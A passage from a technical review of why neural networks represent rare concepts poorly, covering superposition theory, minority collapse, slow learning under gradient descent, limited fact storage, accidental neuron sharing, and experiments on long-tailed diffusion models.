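The total number of features enters the formula only through a logarithm, so it matters much less than the number active at once. Taken at face value, the formula allows a layer 4,096 wide to represent a million features as long as no more than about 550 are active in a typical input. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for a large generator. Guo and colleagues also found that the critical width rises when the number of active features varies more from one input to the next. A crowded street, for example, would probably activate more features than a plain background. They cite a distillation experiment on language models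 as a first sign that real networks have a critical width.

### When some features are rarer than others

Guo and colleagues made the frequencies unequal by letting them fall with rank, $p_i \propto i^{-\epsilon}$, where a larger $\epsilon$ means a steeper fall. The critical width was higher than with equal frequencies because the rarest features got a direction last. But the total loss was lower because the network could concentrate on the most frequent features.

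Among the features the network kept, frequent ones also got more room. Guo and colleagues measured this with the leverage score $h_i$, the number of dimensions that feature $i$ effectively occupies. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to $m$. The squared overlaps of feature $i$ with all the others add up to about $1/h_i - 1$. In a layer 1,000 wide with 10,000 features, the average score is 0.1, and the squared overlaps of a feature with that score add up to about 9. A feature with a score of 0.05 would have a total of about 19, and about twice the crosstalk variance.

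In the trained networks, rarer features had lower scores and more negative biases. They received more crosstalk and were filtered more heavily, though their longer directions made up for part of the loss. According to this theory, a layer above the critical width still represents a rare concept, but the representation is noisy and the concept's weak appearances may go unnoticed.

This evidence comes from features with mildly unequal frequencies. The main example has an exponent of $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an average of 10 active features. The most common feature is about six times as frequent as the rarest, which appears in 0.08% of inputs, compared with an average of 0.1%. With an exponent of 1, the ratio would be 10,000. Liu and colleagues measured exponents close to 1 for word fragments in four collections of text, and the exponent for concepts in captioned images is presumably also well above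 0.2.

With an average of 10 active features, an exponent of 1 would require the most common feature to appear in more than 100% of inputs, so Guo and colleagues reduced the average to one active feature to test steeper frequencies. Kept and dropped features were clearly separated up to an exponent of about 1. At an exponent of 2, the lengths of the directions varied continuously with rank, even in narrow layers. In a real network, the representation of a very rare concept may improve gradually with width, with no definite width at which the concept first appears.

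The equations do allow a rough estimate for a much rarer feature. Suppose we add one with $p = 0.00005$, 100 times rarer than the others, to the earlier layer, which is 1,000 wide with 50 active features. If it receives the same crosstalk as the others, the best cutoff rises from 0.6 to about 0.9, because false alarms now matter more relative to real appearances. The loss per appearance rises from 0.21 to about 0.38, still far below the 1.33 for dropping the feature. If crowding also doubled its crosstalk variance, the cutoff would be about 1.35 and the loss about 0.8. The network would then miss roughly two thirds of the feature's appearances, but storing it would still give a lower loss than dropping it.

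In this estimate (again, not in the paper), rarity by itself does limited harm because the bias can adapt to it. Crowding in the rare feature's part of the space matters much more. Rarity is less harmful here than it was with five features in a plane, where a feature 2.5 times rarer than its neighbours lost its direction.

### How limited space is divided

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) give a more general account of the competition for space in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. They treat capacity (the dimensionality $D_i$ of the small networks) as a budget and work out which division of it gives the lowest loss. At that division, a little extra capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions, or the network could improve by moving capacity from one feature to another. A feature gets no capacity if even its first increment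 would reduce the loss by less than this common value, and a whole dimension if its last increment still reduces the loss by more.

If giving a feature more capacity brings diminishing returns, many features share dimensions, each getting part of one. If returns increase instead, the best division of capacity gives some features a full dimension and the rest nothing.

Scherlis and colleagues calculate exactly how much of a dimension each feature gets in their network with a quadratic activation. Suppose the network has 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, and each feature is present in 1% of inputs, with values spread evenly around zero. If all features but one are equally important, their formulas give the remaining feature a full dimension once it is about nine times as important as the others, and nothing once it is less than about a tenth as important. Doubling the number of dimensions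 lowers the second threshold to about a twentieth. These thresholds are for importance and can't be read as frequencies.

The two theories disagree about equally important sparse features. In the quadratic network, each feature gets the same share $m/n$, however narrow the layer, while the narrow networks of Guo and colleagues kept some features and dropped others. The ReLU and the bias probably explain the difference. A feature with a tiny share of a dimension would receive so much crosstalk that filtering it out with the ReLU and bias would remove nearly all of the feature's signal. The first bit of capacity therefore helps very little, and returns increase before they diminish, so the best division of capacity leaves some features out.

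### Weak and strong superposition

Liu and colleagues studied steeper frequency distributions, with exponents up to 2, in networks with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. They controlled superposition through the training rule. With ordinary weight decay, roughly the $m$ most frequent features got a direction and the rest got none, which they call weak superposition. When they replaced weight decay with a rule that pulled the length of every direction towards 1, the network represented all features, which they call strong superposition.

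Under weak superposition, the loss is 4/3 times the total frequency of the dropped features. When the frequency exponent $\alpha$ is above 1, the loss falls with width $m$ roughly as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$, so at $\alpha = 1.2$ doubling the width removes only 13% of it. Under strong superposition, doubling the width halves the loss unless the frequencies fall off very steeply ($\alpha$ above about 1.5). Strong superposition also gave a lower loss at the same width.

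Those networks represented their rare features because the training rule pushed them to. The results show that keeping every feature can be better on average, but they don't show that ordinary training would keep them all. Guo and colleagues used no weight decay, and their narrow networks still dropped features.

Even under strong superposition, rare features overlapped more than frequent ones. Up to about $m^2/2$ of the most frequent features had nearly perpendicular directions, with squared overlaps of about $1/m$. In some networks, the mean squared overlap of the rest was close to 1 and hardly fell as the layer widened. Liu and colleagues explain this by picturing the rare features in a narrow region, where they lie close together but away from the frequent ones. They admit that this picture is too simple, and that the space given to a feature probably shrinks gradually as the feature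 becomes rarer.

If this theory is broadly right, it changes two of the overlap explanation's predictions. First, a rare concept should be confused mostly with other rare concepts, so its errors need not show traces of common ones. Second, its errors need not fall steadily as the layer widens. They could stay high until the layer is wide enough for that concept to join the well-separated group, whose maximum size of $m^2/2$ quadruples each time the width $m$ doubles.

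The length of a feature's direction is a poor guide to how well a network represents that feature. Frequent features tended to have longer directions in the networks of Liu and colleagues but shorter ones in those of Guo and colleagues. The different training rules may explain this.

### What the output layers of language models show

To see which regime real models are in, Liu and colleagues looked at the last matrix of open language models with about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. This matrix has one row for each word fragment in the vocabulary. The vocabularies are much larger than the models' widths, yet no row had a length near zero, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the models are in strong superposition. Mean squared overlap fell with width, but so noisily that they didn't fit a line to it. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell with width $m$ as $1/m^{0.91}$,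 close to the predicted $1/m$.

This suggests that the models don't simply leave out rare word fragments. But the measurements give little evidence of how good the rare rows are, for three reasons.

The overlap is an average over all pairs of rows. Suppose a model 4,096 wide has a vocabulary of 50,000, and the 500 rarest fragments all overlap with each other by 0.5. Pairs of these fragments make up only 0.01% of all pairs, so they would add about 0.000025 to an average of roughly 0.00024, which is easy to miss in noisy data. Splitting the overlaps by fragment frequency would reveal such a cluster, but Liu and colleagues did this only for their toy networks.

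A row can also be long without representing its fragment well. A language model has to give every fragment a probability, and a row can help keep its fragment from being predicted in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why all the rows have substantial lengths. Even a fragment that almost never appears could get a long row this way.

Finally, a word fragment is a poor substitute for a concept. "Pay phone" consists of common fragments, and whatever represents the object itself would be in the middle layers. The number of features there is unknown and could exceed $m^2/2$, even though the size of a large model's vocabulary doesn't.

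### What a layer could store and read back

Other theoretical work studies how much a layer of a given width could hold under the best possible arrangement. In slides for a talk on their paper, Liu and colleagues reconcile such results with a loss that falls only as $1/m$. They point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the width when the tolerated overlap is fixed, while the typical squared overlap between features falls as $1/m$ when the number of features is fixed.

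How much width a layer needs also depends on how the next step reads it, as Shi and colleagues stress in their survey. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* for layers that must allow accurate readings for every combination of $k$ active features out of $n$. A width on the order of $k \log(n/k)$ is enough if any decoding method is allowed, but the width has to grow almost as fast as $k^2$ if each feature needs its own linear readout. Giving each readout a bias and an activation function doesn't help much.

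Guo and colleagues' network uses exactly such readouts, yet its critical width is only about $E \ln(n/E)$. The two results are compatible because they assume different inputs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) analyses when the same ReLU readout correctly identifies which features are present. The readout can handle on the order of $m/\log n$ present features when the combination is random, but only on the order of $\sqrt m$ if it has to work for every combination.

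| Readout | Combinations it must handle | Approximate width for $k$ active features out of $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | All | $k \log(n/k)$ |
| Linear | All | $k^2$, times logarithmic factors |
| ReLU with bias | All | $k^2$, times logarithmic factors |
| ReLU with bias | Nearly all random ones | $k \log n$ |

(The table leaves out constant factors, which can matter a good deal at realistic widths.)

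Training minimises the average error over inputs that resemble the training data, so at best it achieves something like the last row. But users don't choose their prompts at random, and someone who asks for a rare object together with several things whose directions overlap with it has picked one of the bad combinations. A low average error doesn't guarantee a low error on that prompt.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also give an exact test for whether a feature can be told apart from the others in every combination of up to $k$ active features. A feature with a direction of length 1 passes if its $k$ largest positive overlaps and the sizes of its $k-1$ largest negative overlaps add up to less than 1. If a feature has many neighbours at overlaps of +0.02 and −0.02, it passes with up to 25 active features. With overlaps of +0.2 and −0.2, it passes with at most two. A few features in a crowded region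 can therefore fail at a value of $k$ where most features in the layer pass.

But overlap between feature directions doesn't always cause interference. The toy network has to read each feature along the direction in which it stores it, while a real network can use a different direction. Garg and colleagues show that interference depends on the overlap between one feature's readout direction and the other features' storage directions. For example, two features stored along (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) overlap by 0.8, but a readout along (1, −1.33) returns the first feature exactly and gives zero for the second. This readout vector has a length of 1.67, so it amplifies other noise by the same factor. With more features than dimensions, no choice of readouts can remove all interference, but a network could protect some features by allowing more interference in others. In that case, estimates based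 only on storage directions may overstate the interference for particular features.

### Why existence does not settle what training finds

A lower bound applies to every network with the kind of readout it covers, so if a layer is too narrow for any arrangement of features to work, training can't produce one that does. An upper bound is weaker evidence about trained networks, because it shows only that some good arrangement exists.

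*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, by Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), shows that we may learn little about a particular feature from such a result. They study a network like that of Elhage and colleagues, but with an odd power such as the cube in place of the ReLU and no bias. With the cube and very sparse features, they prove that the best improvement over always outputting zero is proportional to $m^3$, while perpendicular directions give an improvement proportional only to $m$. To achieve the $m^3$ improvement, they use finite field theory to construct $m^3$ nearly perpendicular directions, and set the directions of all other features to zero. The theorem assumes more than $m^3$ features, so an arrangement can be close to the best possible on average while leaving some features out entirely.

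All features are equally frequent in that theorem, so it makes no difference which ones the construction omits. In real training data, omitting a rare feature raises the average loss less than omitting a common one. The training rule also affects how many features a network keeps. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, networks with the same data and width kept either roughly $m$ features or all 1,000, depending only on the penalty on the weights.

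## Theories that predict the same failure without a shortage of dimensions

A layer with more dimensions than it needs can still handle rare classes badly because of a penalty on large weights, slow training, a limit on what the weights can store, or unlucky starting weights. Any of these could explain a badly rendered rare concept without a shortage of dimensions, and some of them also produce overlapping directions.

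### Minority collapse

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of $K$ classes. The last layer turns a picture into a vector $h$ and holds an output vector $w_k$ for each class. The dot products $w_k \cdot h$ are the scores from which the network computes the probability of each class. To make the problem tractable, they left out the rest of the network and let training choose every $h$ freely to minimise the average cross-entropy loss:

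$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k,\,i}\log\frac{e^{w_k\cdot h_{k,i}}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h_{k,i}}}$$

Here $h_{k,i}$ is the vector for picture $i$ of class $k$, and $N$ is the total number of training pictures. The average squared length of the output vectors has a fixed limit, and so does that of the picture vectors, with every class counting equally. These limits stand in for weight decay. If all classes are the same size, the best output vectors point as far from each other as possible.

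Suppose $K_A$ majority classes have $n_A$ pictures each and $K_B$ minority classes have only $n_B$ each. As the ratio $R = n_A/n_B$ grows, the minority classes' output vectors move closer together, and they coincide once $R$ reaches a finite threshold. The network then gives all minority classes the same probability, whatever the picture shows. Fang and colleagues found this threshold numerically and proved that the vectors coincide in the limit of infinite $R$. The proof assumes at least as many dimensions as classes, so every class could have its own direction.

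A network needs long vectors to tell two classes apart confidently, but the total length available across all classes is limited. The rarer the minority classes are, the less separating them lowers the average loss, so the best solution uses the length for other classes.

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, derived an exact threshold for a version with penalties $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$ in place of the limits. Writing $\lambda = \sqrt{\lambda_W \lambda_H}$, the minority classes collapse once

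$$R \ge \frac{1}{K_A}\left(\frac{1}{\lambda\sqrt{n_B}} - K_B\right)$$

With five majority classes, five minority classes, 100 pictures per minority class and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the threshold is 199. A penalty ten times as strong lowers it to 19. The threshold doesn't depend on the width of the layer, as long as the width is at least $K$.

A layer can fail to represent a class even when it has a free dimension for that class. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2024) requires the entries of $h$ to be zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU. In the best solution, every class with at most $N^2\lambda_W\lambda_H K/(K-1)$ examples has $h = 0$, while the remaining classes have perpendicular vectors. Guo and colleagues found a similar partial representation in narrow layers, but here narrowness is not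 the cause. The classes with $h = 0$ also share one output vector, which is generally not zero, so a long output vector doesn't prove that the network has learned the class.

Fang and colleagues confirmed the collapse in two standard types of image classifier, VGG and ResNet. They also trained networks on five or six pictures per minority class, with majority classes that were either equally small or 1,000 times larger. The networks trained with the larger majority classes were less accurate on new pictures from the minority classes. A shortage of minority examples can't explain the difference, because the number was the same in both cases.

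It is less clear how far the theory applies to generators. Language models choose among more tokens than their layers have dimensions, a case that Dang and colleagues leave open, and diffusion models predict noise instead of choosing from a list of classes. Even for image classifiers, Hong and Ling found that trained networks differed noticeably from the theory's solutions.

### Slow learning

A network may also do badly on rare classes because it hasn't finished learning them. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 language model on Wikipedia text and tracked the loss separately for frequent and infrequent word fragments. Ordinary gradient descent made little or no progress on the infrequent ones. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, made progress on both.

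Gradient descent learns rare classes slowly because each class contributes to the gradient in proportion to its frequency $\pi_k$. Kunstner and colleagues proved this for a simplified problem in which examples within a class are identical and different classes are perpendicular. After training time $t$, the loss on class $k$ is of order $1/(\pi_k t)$, so a class 1,000 times rarer than another takes about 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. Larger steps don't solve the problem in general, because they make training unstable on the common classes. Sign descent, a simple relative of Adam that uses the gradient's sign but not its size, reduces the loss exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on frequency.

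The researchers reproduced the effect with pictures of handwritten digits. They started with the ten usual classes, with about 5,000 pictures each, and added about 10,000 classes of five pictures each, made by copying digits and marking them with a barcode in the corner. Gradient descent learned the original classes and made almost no progress on the new ones. Every training step used the whole dataset, so the failure didn't happen because random samples included the rare pictures too seldom.

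Language models are usually trained with Adam, so slow learning in this extreme form probably isn't what limits them. The results also mainly concern training loss, and a network can fit five pictures perfectly but still fail on a sixth.

### Overlap as a result of poor learning

Slow learning can itself produce overlapping directions. Kunstner and colleagues show that if the output vectors of a linear classifier with $c$ classes all start at zero, the first step of gradient descent moves $w_k$ in proportion to

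$$\pi_k\,\bar{x}_k - \frac{1}{c}\,\bar{x}$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is the average input in class $k$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average of all inputs. The first term is specific to the class. The second is the same for every class, and for a very rare class it is much the larger of the two. The rare classes' vectors therefore all start out in nearly the same direction, away from the average input.

As an example (not from the paper), take 1,000 classes and let the inputs of class $k$ be $u + e_k$, where $u$ is common to all inputs, $e_k$ is specific to the class, and all these vectors are perpendicular and have length one. After one step, the output vectors of two classes that are ten times rarer than average have a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine is close to 0 for two classes of average frequency and about 0.45 for two that are ten times more common than average.

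This example needs 1,001 dimensions and has them, so adding more would change nothing. As training continues, the part of each vector that is specific to its class grows, and the vectors for rare classes separate. Early in training, the rare classes have both the largest overlaps and the largest errors because they have had too little training. Someone who measured the network only at that stage might wrongly conclude that the overlaps caused the errors.

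Minority collapse calls for similar caution, because there the overlap results from a weight penalty combined with unbalanced data. Fang and colleagues tried to undo the overlap by showing the network each minority example up to 1,000 times as often. The more they repeated the examples, the further apart the minority output vectors moved. Moderate repetition improved accuracy on the minority classes, in one case from 20% to 57%. But in their tests on pictures of clothing, the highest rate never gave the best accuracy, so separating the vectors was not enough to make the network good at recognising the classes.

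A correlation between overlap and error therefore doesn't show which causes the other, and the same is true of the overlap between head and tail classes in diffusion models. Changing the overlap while keeping the data and the amount of training the same would give better evidence.

### Too few exposures and too little storage

Studies of synthetic facts measure how many times a fact must appear in training for a model to remember it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. Because they drew the attributes at random, they could calculate how much information a model had stored. A birth date with 67,200 possible values, for example, contains about 16 bits.

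Models that had seen each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, across a wide range of depths and widths. At 100 exposures the figure fell to about 1 bit. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters has room for roughly 4 million of these people. (A later estimate, which *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites, is about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.)

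Other text in the training data can greatly reduce how much a model stores about a subject. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts junk text, models stored about 20 times less about the people at 100 exposures than they did without the junk. With a special marker in front of every biography, they stored only two times less. The marker did not widen the layers or add exposures, so neither a lack of width nor a lack of repetition can fully explain the original drop.

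Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found sharp thresholds in such mixtures. They trained a model with 70 million parameters on web text and 320,000 synthetic biographies. When biographies made up 25% of the data or less, the model recalled almost none of the facts, and accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. At 20%, accuracy was still near zero after they extended training until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, although 1,000 exposures had been plenty in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, where the model had nothing else to learn.

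Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited storage. Using one bit to store a fact reduces the average loss in proportion to the fact's frequency, while using it for patterns in web text reduces the loss by an amount that shrinks as the model grows. The best use of the storage includes the fact only if its frequency is above the point where the two gains are equal. If the loss on web text falls with model size $M$ as $M^{-\alpha}$, this threshold frequency is

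$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Their models had an exponent of 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28. At the measured exponent, a model twice as large can learn facts about 2.2 times rarer. Three families of open language models showed a broadly similar pattern on questions about Wikipedia topics, with page views as a proxy for frequency.

Throwing away data can therefore help. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues kept a random 56% of them, so that each appeared more often, accuracy on the full original set rose to 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero.

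This resembles the competition between features in a toy network, but the limit is on the total information in the weights, and a fact can be missing even if all the relevant directions are clean. For example, a model may have a clean direction for "St. Louis" but no link from a particular person to that city. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise reports that the number of facts a model can hold grows linearly with its size and that low-frequency facts are hard to memorise. This limit may matter less for Wikipedia facts in the largest models, though, since the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested had encoded at least 95% of them.

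### Sharing by accident

Two features can also end up on the same neuron by chance. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) trained networks much like those of Elhage and colleagues, but with enough neurons for every feature and a penalty that pushed each feature onto a single neuron. Each feature tended to settle on the neuron it was most strongly connected to in the random starting weights.

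With $m$ neurons, any two features have a chance of $1/m$ of starting out on the same one. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere and one of them eventually moves. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference and both stay. Half of the collisions therefore survive, which for $n$ features gives about

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2m} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

shared neurons. Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed well with this formula. Even with 16 neurons per feature, it predicts about four shared neurons. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can cause accidental sharing too.

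The two features do overlap here, because they point in opposite directions along one axis. But no training example contained more than one feature, so sharing an axis did not increase the training loss. If features did occur together, training would tend to separate them, though presumably least for pairs of rare features, which seldom coincide. Rare features would then be the most likely to keep sharing an axis.

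Counting shared neurons wouldn't show how often this happens in real models, since features with perpendicular directions can share neurons too. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) adds that a neuron may seem to respond to several concepts only because one word, such as "bank", names them all.

### Telling the accounts apart

These accounts also make some of the overlap explanation's four predictions. The table treats each mechanism separately, though several could operate in the same model.

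| Account | More overlap, more error at equal frequency | Errors fall with width | Errors resemble overlapping concepts | Errors grow when those concepts are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority collapse | No, equally frequent classes fare alike | No, once there is a dimension per class | Yes, within the collapsed group | No prediction |
| Slow learning | Yes, if some classes are learned faster | No | No, they resemble common concepts | No |
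| Limited storage | No prediction | Only through the number of parameters | No, they resemble typical guesses | No |
| Accidental sharing | Yes | Yes, collisions become fewer | No, the remaining overlaps are negative | Yes |

Weight decay is the natural thing to vary in a test for minority collapse. If weakening it at a fixed width restores the rare classes, and widening the layer at a fixed penalty doesn't, then the layer had enough dimensions all along. The reverse result would favour crowding. (Weakening the penalty alone would be ambiguous, since it also changed how many features the toy networks of Liu and colleagues kept.)

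To test whether slow learning explains the failure, one can keep the layer width and the mix of data fixed and train for longer, or switch from gradient descent to Adam. If crowding is the cause, the error on rare concepts should level off at a value that depends on the width. If the error keeps falling to the same low level in both narrow and wide layers, the rare concepts only needed more training.

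Limited storage is harder to separate from crowding, because widening a network normally adds parameters too. Comparing a narrow, deep network with a wide, shallow one with the same number of parameters avoids this problem. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that the two would store about the same number of facts. If the narrow network still did worse on rare concepts, particularly when it had to represent several at once, that would point to interference.

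Accidental sharing is a form of overlap, so it makes nearly the same predictions as the overlap explanation, but it depends on the starting weights. Retraining the network from new random weights should make different pairs of features overlap, so the network should do badly on different concepts. With a shortage of dimensions, it should do badly on mostly the same rare concepts every time.

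## Controlled training: unbalanced data and narrower models

In ordinary image or text datasets, rare concepts differ from common ones in many ways besides frequency. Researchers can separate these differences from the effect of rarity by unbalancing the training data themselves, or by training models of several widths on the same data. Most recent experiments do only one of these, and few measure overlap.

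### Overlapping classes in a diffusion model

In *CORAL*, Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues (2025) looked for overlap inside diffusion models trained on unbalanced sets of pictures. The models use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the noisy picture in stages to a compact bottleneck layer and then expands it back to full size. Skip connections carry detail past the bottleneck.

The researchers made long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Airplane, the most common class, had 5,000 pictures. Truck, the rarest, had 50 in one version and 5 in another, with the other classes in between. They also used a version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with 500 pictures in the most common and 5 in the rarest. Another set, CelebA-5, contains faces sorted by hair (black, brown, blond, grey or bald), and its largest class is nearly 15 times as large as its smallest.

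Rodriguez and colleagues fed real pictures into the trained models and mapped the bottleneck activations with t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions while keeping near neighbours together. In a model trained on balanced data, the classes formed moderately separate clusters. In one trained on the 100-to-1 data, the clusters of rare classes lay largely inside those of common classes. They attribute "feature borrowing", in which pictures of a rare class show features of common ones, to this overlap.

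To test whether scarcity alone could cause the overlap, they trained models on balanced sets with as few as 100 pictures per class. The points on the map then scattered instead of gathering inside other classes' clouds. With 50 pictures per class, the model produced near-copies of its training pictures. The overlap therefore seems to occur only when small classes are trained alongside large ones, though a stricter control would have kept the 50 trucks and changed only the number of other pictures.

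As a remedy, they added a loss that separates the classes. A small linear layer turns the bottleneck activations for picture $i$ into a vector $z_i$ of length one, and the extra loss for that picture is

$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{q \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_q/\tau}}{\sum_{s \neq i} e^{z_i \cdot z_s/\tau}}$$

Here $P(i)$ contains the other pictures of the same class in the training batch, $s$ runs over all the other pictures in the batch, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss is low when $z_i$ points the same way as the vectors of its own class and away from the rest.

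The main measure of quality was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares an image classifier's responses to real and generated pictures; a lower FID is better.

| Training data | FID, standard loss | FID, with separating loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 to 1 | 6.17 | 5.32 | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 to 1 | 13.05 | 11.03 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, balanced | 3.84 | 3.30 | 14% |
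| CIFAR-100, 100 to 1 | 7.70 | 5.37 | 30% |
| CIFAR-100, balanced | 3.91 | 2.86 | 27% |
| CelebA-5 | 10.28 | 8.12 | 21% |

For trucks in the 1,000-to-1 set, the FID fell by about 12%.

### Why the gain is weak evidence for overlap

The table shows that the separating loss helped almost as much, in proportion, on balanced data as on unbalanced data. This is a problem for the causal claim, because if the loss worked by undoing an overlap that imbalance had caused, it should help much less where there is no imbalance. The absolute gains were larger on the unbalanced sets, where there was more error to remove. Trucks also didn't gain more than the set as a whole, although FIDs for one class and for a whole set aren't strictly comparable.

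The loss can also rarely pull the trucks together. With 5 trucks among about 9,300 pictures and batches of 128, a truck shares its batch with another truck only about one time in 20. The loss must therefore affect trucks mainly by pushing other classes away from them or by improving the network overall.

Two classes of pictures can overlap on these maps even when their feature directions do not. For example, two classes in a layer 256 wide might have perpendicular average activations of length one, with individual pictures scattered around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every dimension. Two pictures of the same class are then typically 4.5 apart, and two of different classes 4.7. If there are 100 airplanes for every truck, most of a truck's nearest neighbours will be airplanes, so a map based on neighbours would put the trucks inside the airplane cloud. But along the line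 between the two averages, the classes are 1.4 apart, which is seven times the standard deviation, so a linear readout could tell them apart almost perfectly.

Conversely, two very tight clouds whose averages are 20 degrees apart would look cleanly separated on a map, even though the cosine similarity between their average directions is 0.94.

Rodriguez and colleagues ran the same long-tailed pictures through the models trained on balanced and unbalanced data, so the unbalanced training did change the activations. The maps can't show whether that training moved the class directions closer together or made the pictures scatter more, and the paper gives no numerical measure of overlap.

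Ten classes are far too few to fill a bottleneck with hundreds of dimensions. If the directions did move together, the result would be closer to minority collapse, which also occurs in layers with spare dimensions.

The evidence on borrowing is also mixed. The most detailed example concerns tulips, a rare class in CIFAR-100. One model drew small tulips on large areas of grass, apparently borrowed from the animal classes. But that model was trained with an earlier method, class-balancing diffusion, which deliberately encourages similar outputs across classes, so the method may have caused the borrowing. Tulips generated with the separating loss also had colours borrowed from related classes, which Rodriguez and colleagues count as useful generalisation.

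### A remedy that partly does the opposite

Chen, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model*, object that a loss like this one pulls pictures of the same class together, when pictures of rare classes are often too alike already. Their method spreads out the network's internal representations of all pictures, whatever their class. It also makes the network's prediction for a given class resemble its prediction without any class label, mainly in the early, noisy steps of generation. This lets the network apply what it has learned from common classes about the rough layout of a picture to rare ones.

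They tested it on a long-tailed version of ImageNet, a large set of photographs, in which the class "red wine" has only 13 pictures. The FID for tail classes fell from 33.9 to 22.5. This suggests that making classes more alike can help the rare ones, at least early in generation. The two remedies don't directly contradict each other, because the separating loss of Rodriguez and colleagues is weighted most heavily when the picture is nearly clean, as it is late in generation. Still, they make it hard to argue that all overlap between classes is harmful.

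Two comparisons by Chen and colleagues are relevant to slow learning. With width and data unchanged, their standard model's FID on the tail classes improved from 52.8 after 250,000 training steps to 33.9 after 900,000, and was still improving at the end. On a smaller set of pictures, showing the tail classes more often lowered their FID from 40.1 to 33.6, while the new losses alone lowered it only to 37.9. Combining the two gave 30.4, and balanced data gave 25.6. A good part of the error on rare classes therefore disappeared without a wider network.

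### Why common classes can take over early in generation

Imbalance can also cause borrowing through the timing of generation. Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, analysed a simplified diffusion model in which each class is a round cloud of points. At time $t$, the original picture is still present in the noisy one at a strength of $e^{-t}$, and generation runs from large $t$ down to zero. For pictures made of $N$ numbers, a class that makes up a share $b$ of the data becomes distinguishable at about

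$$t = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(N b)$$

give or take a constant. For a class with a 1% share, the picture has to be ten times as strong relative to its original scale as it would if nearly all the data belonged to that class. Until then, the model has only the common classes to go by. This could explain why a rare object ends up in a layout typical of common ones, although Nicoletti and colleagues checked the delay only in simulations of their simplified model.

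They also found that how fast a class is learned depends more on how varied its images are than on how frequent it is, with more varied classes learned first. U-Nets trained on pairs of clothing classes, each pair including sneakers, generally memorized the more varied partner class sooner, and changing the share of sneakers (25, 50 or 75%) only modified this order. In the usual long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, truck is always the rarest class and airplane the most common, so the effect of rarity is hard to separate from other differences between the classes.

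### Holding the number of rare pictures fixed

*Imbalance in Balance* (2025) reports a more direct test of imbalance in text-to-image models. The researchers trained a model that had seen neither pianos nor submarines for 20,000 steps on pictures of each, but never both together. They then used 25 captions to ask for the two together and had another AI model check the results. They did the same with volcanoes and twins.

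| Concepts | Common | Rare | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano and submarine | 3,000 | 30 | 16% |
| Piano and submarine | 15,000 | 150 | 20% |
| Piano and submarine | 150 | 150 | 56% |
| Volcano and twins | 1,000 | 100 | 28% |
| Volcano and twins | 5,000 | 500 | 20% |
| Volcano and twins | 500 | 500 | 64% |

Training on five times as much data made little difference, but removing 99% of the pictures of the common concept nearly tripled the success rate. The number of pictures of the rare concept stayed at 150, so something other than a lack of them must have limited the model.

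The experiment doesn't rule out slow learning as an explanation. The description implies, but doesn't state, that the balanced runs were equally long. If they were, the rare concept's share of the training rose from 1% to 50%, so the model saw each rare picture about 50 times as often. Slow learning could also explain why Fang and colleagues' classifiers did worse on minority classes when the majority was larger.

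A simulation in *Imbalance in Balance* shows borrowing in almost its simplest form. The researchers trained a small network to generate points in a plane from two classes, in a ratio of 99 to 1. When generating the rare class, the network placed points too close to the common one. A shortage of dimensions is an unlikely cause, since there were only two classes in a two-dimensional space.

The paper proposes giving more weight to the parts of a picture that the model predicts poorly without a caption. These parts tend to belong to rare concepts. In a billion-parameter model trained from scratch on the same 31 million pictures, this raised the success rate on a public test of combined concepts from 46% to 63%, so width alone can't have set the limit at 46%. Competition for space could still have contributed, because in the toy networks a rare feature also gets a direction when its errors are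 given more weight.

### Diffusion models of different widths

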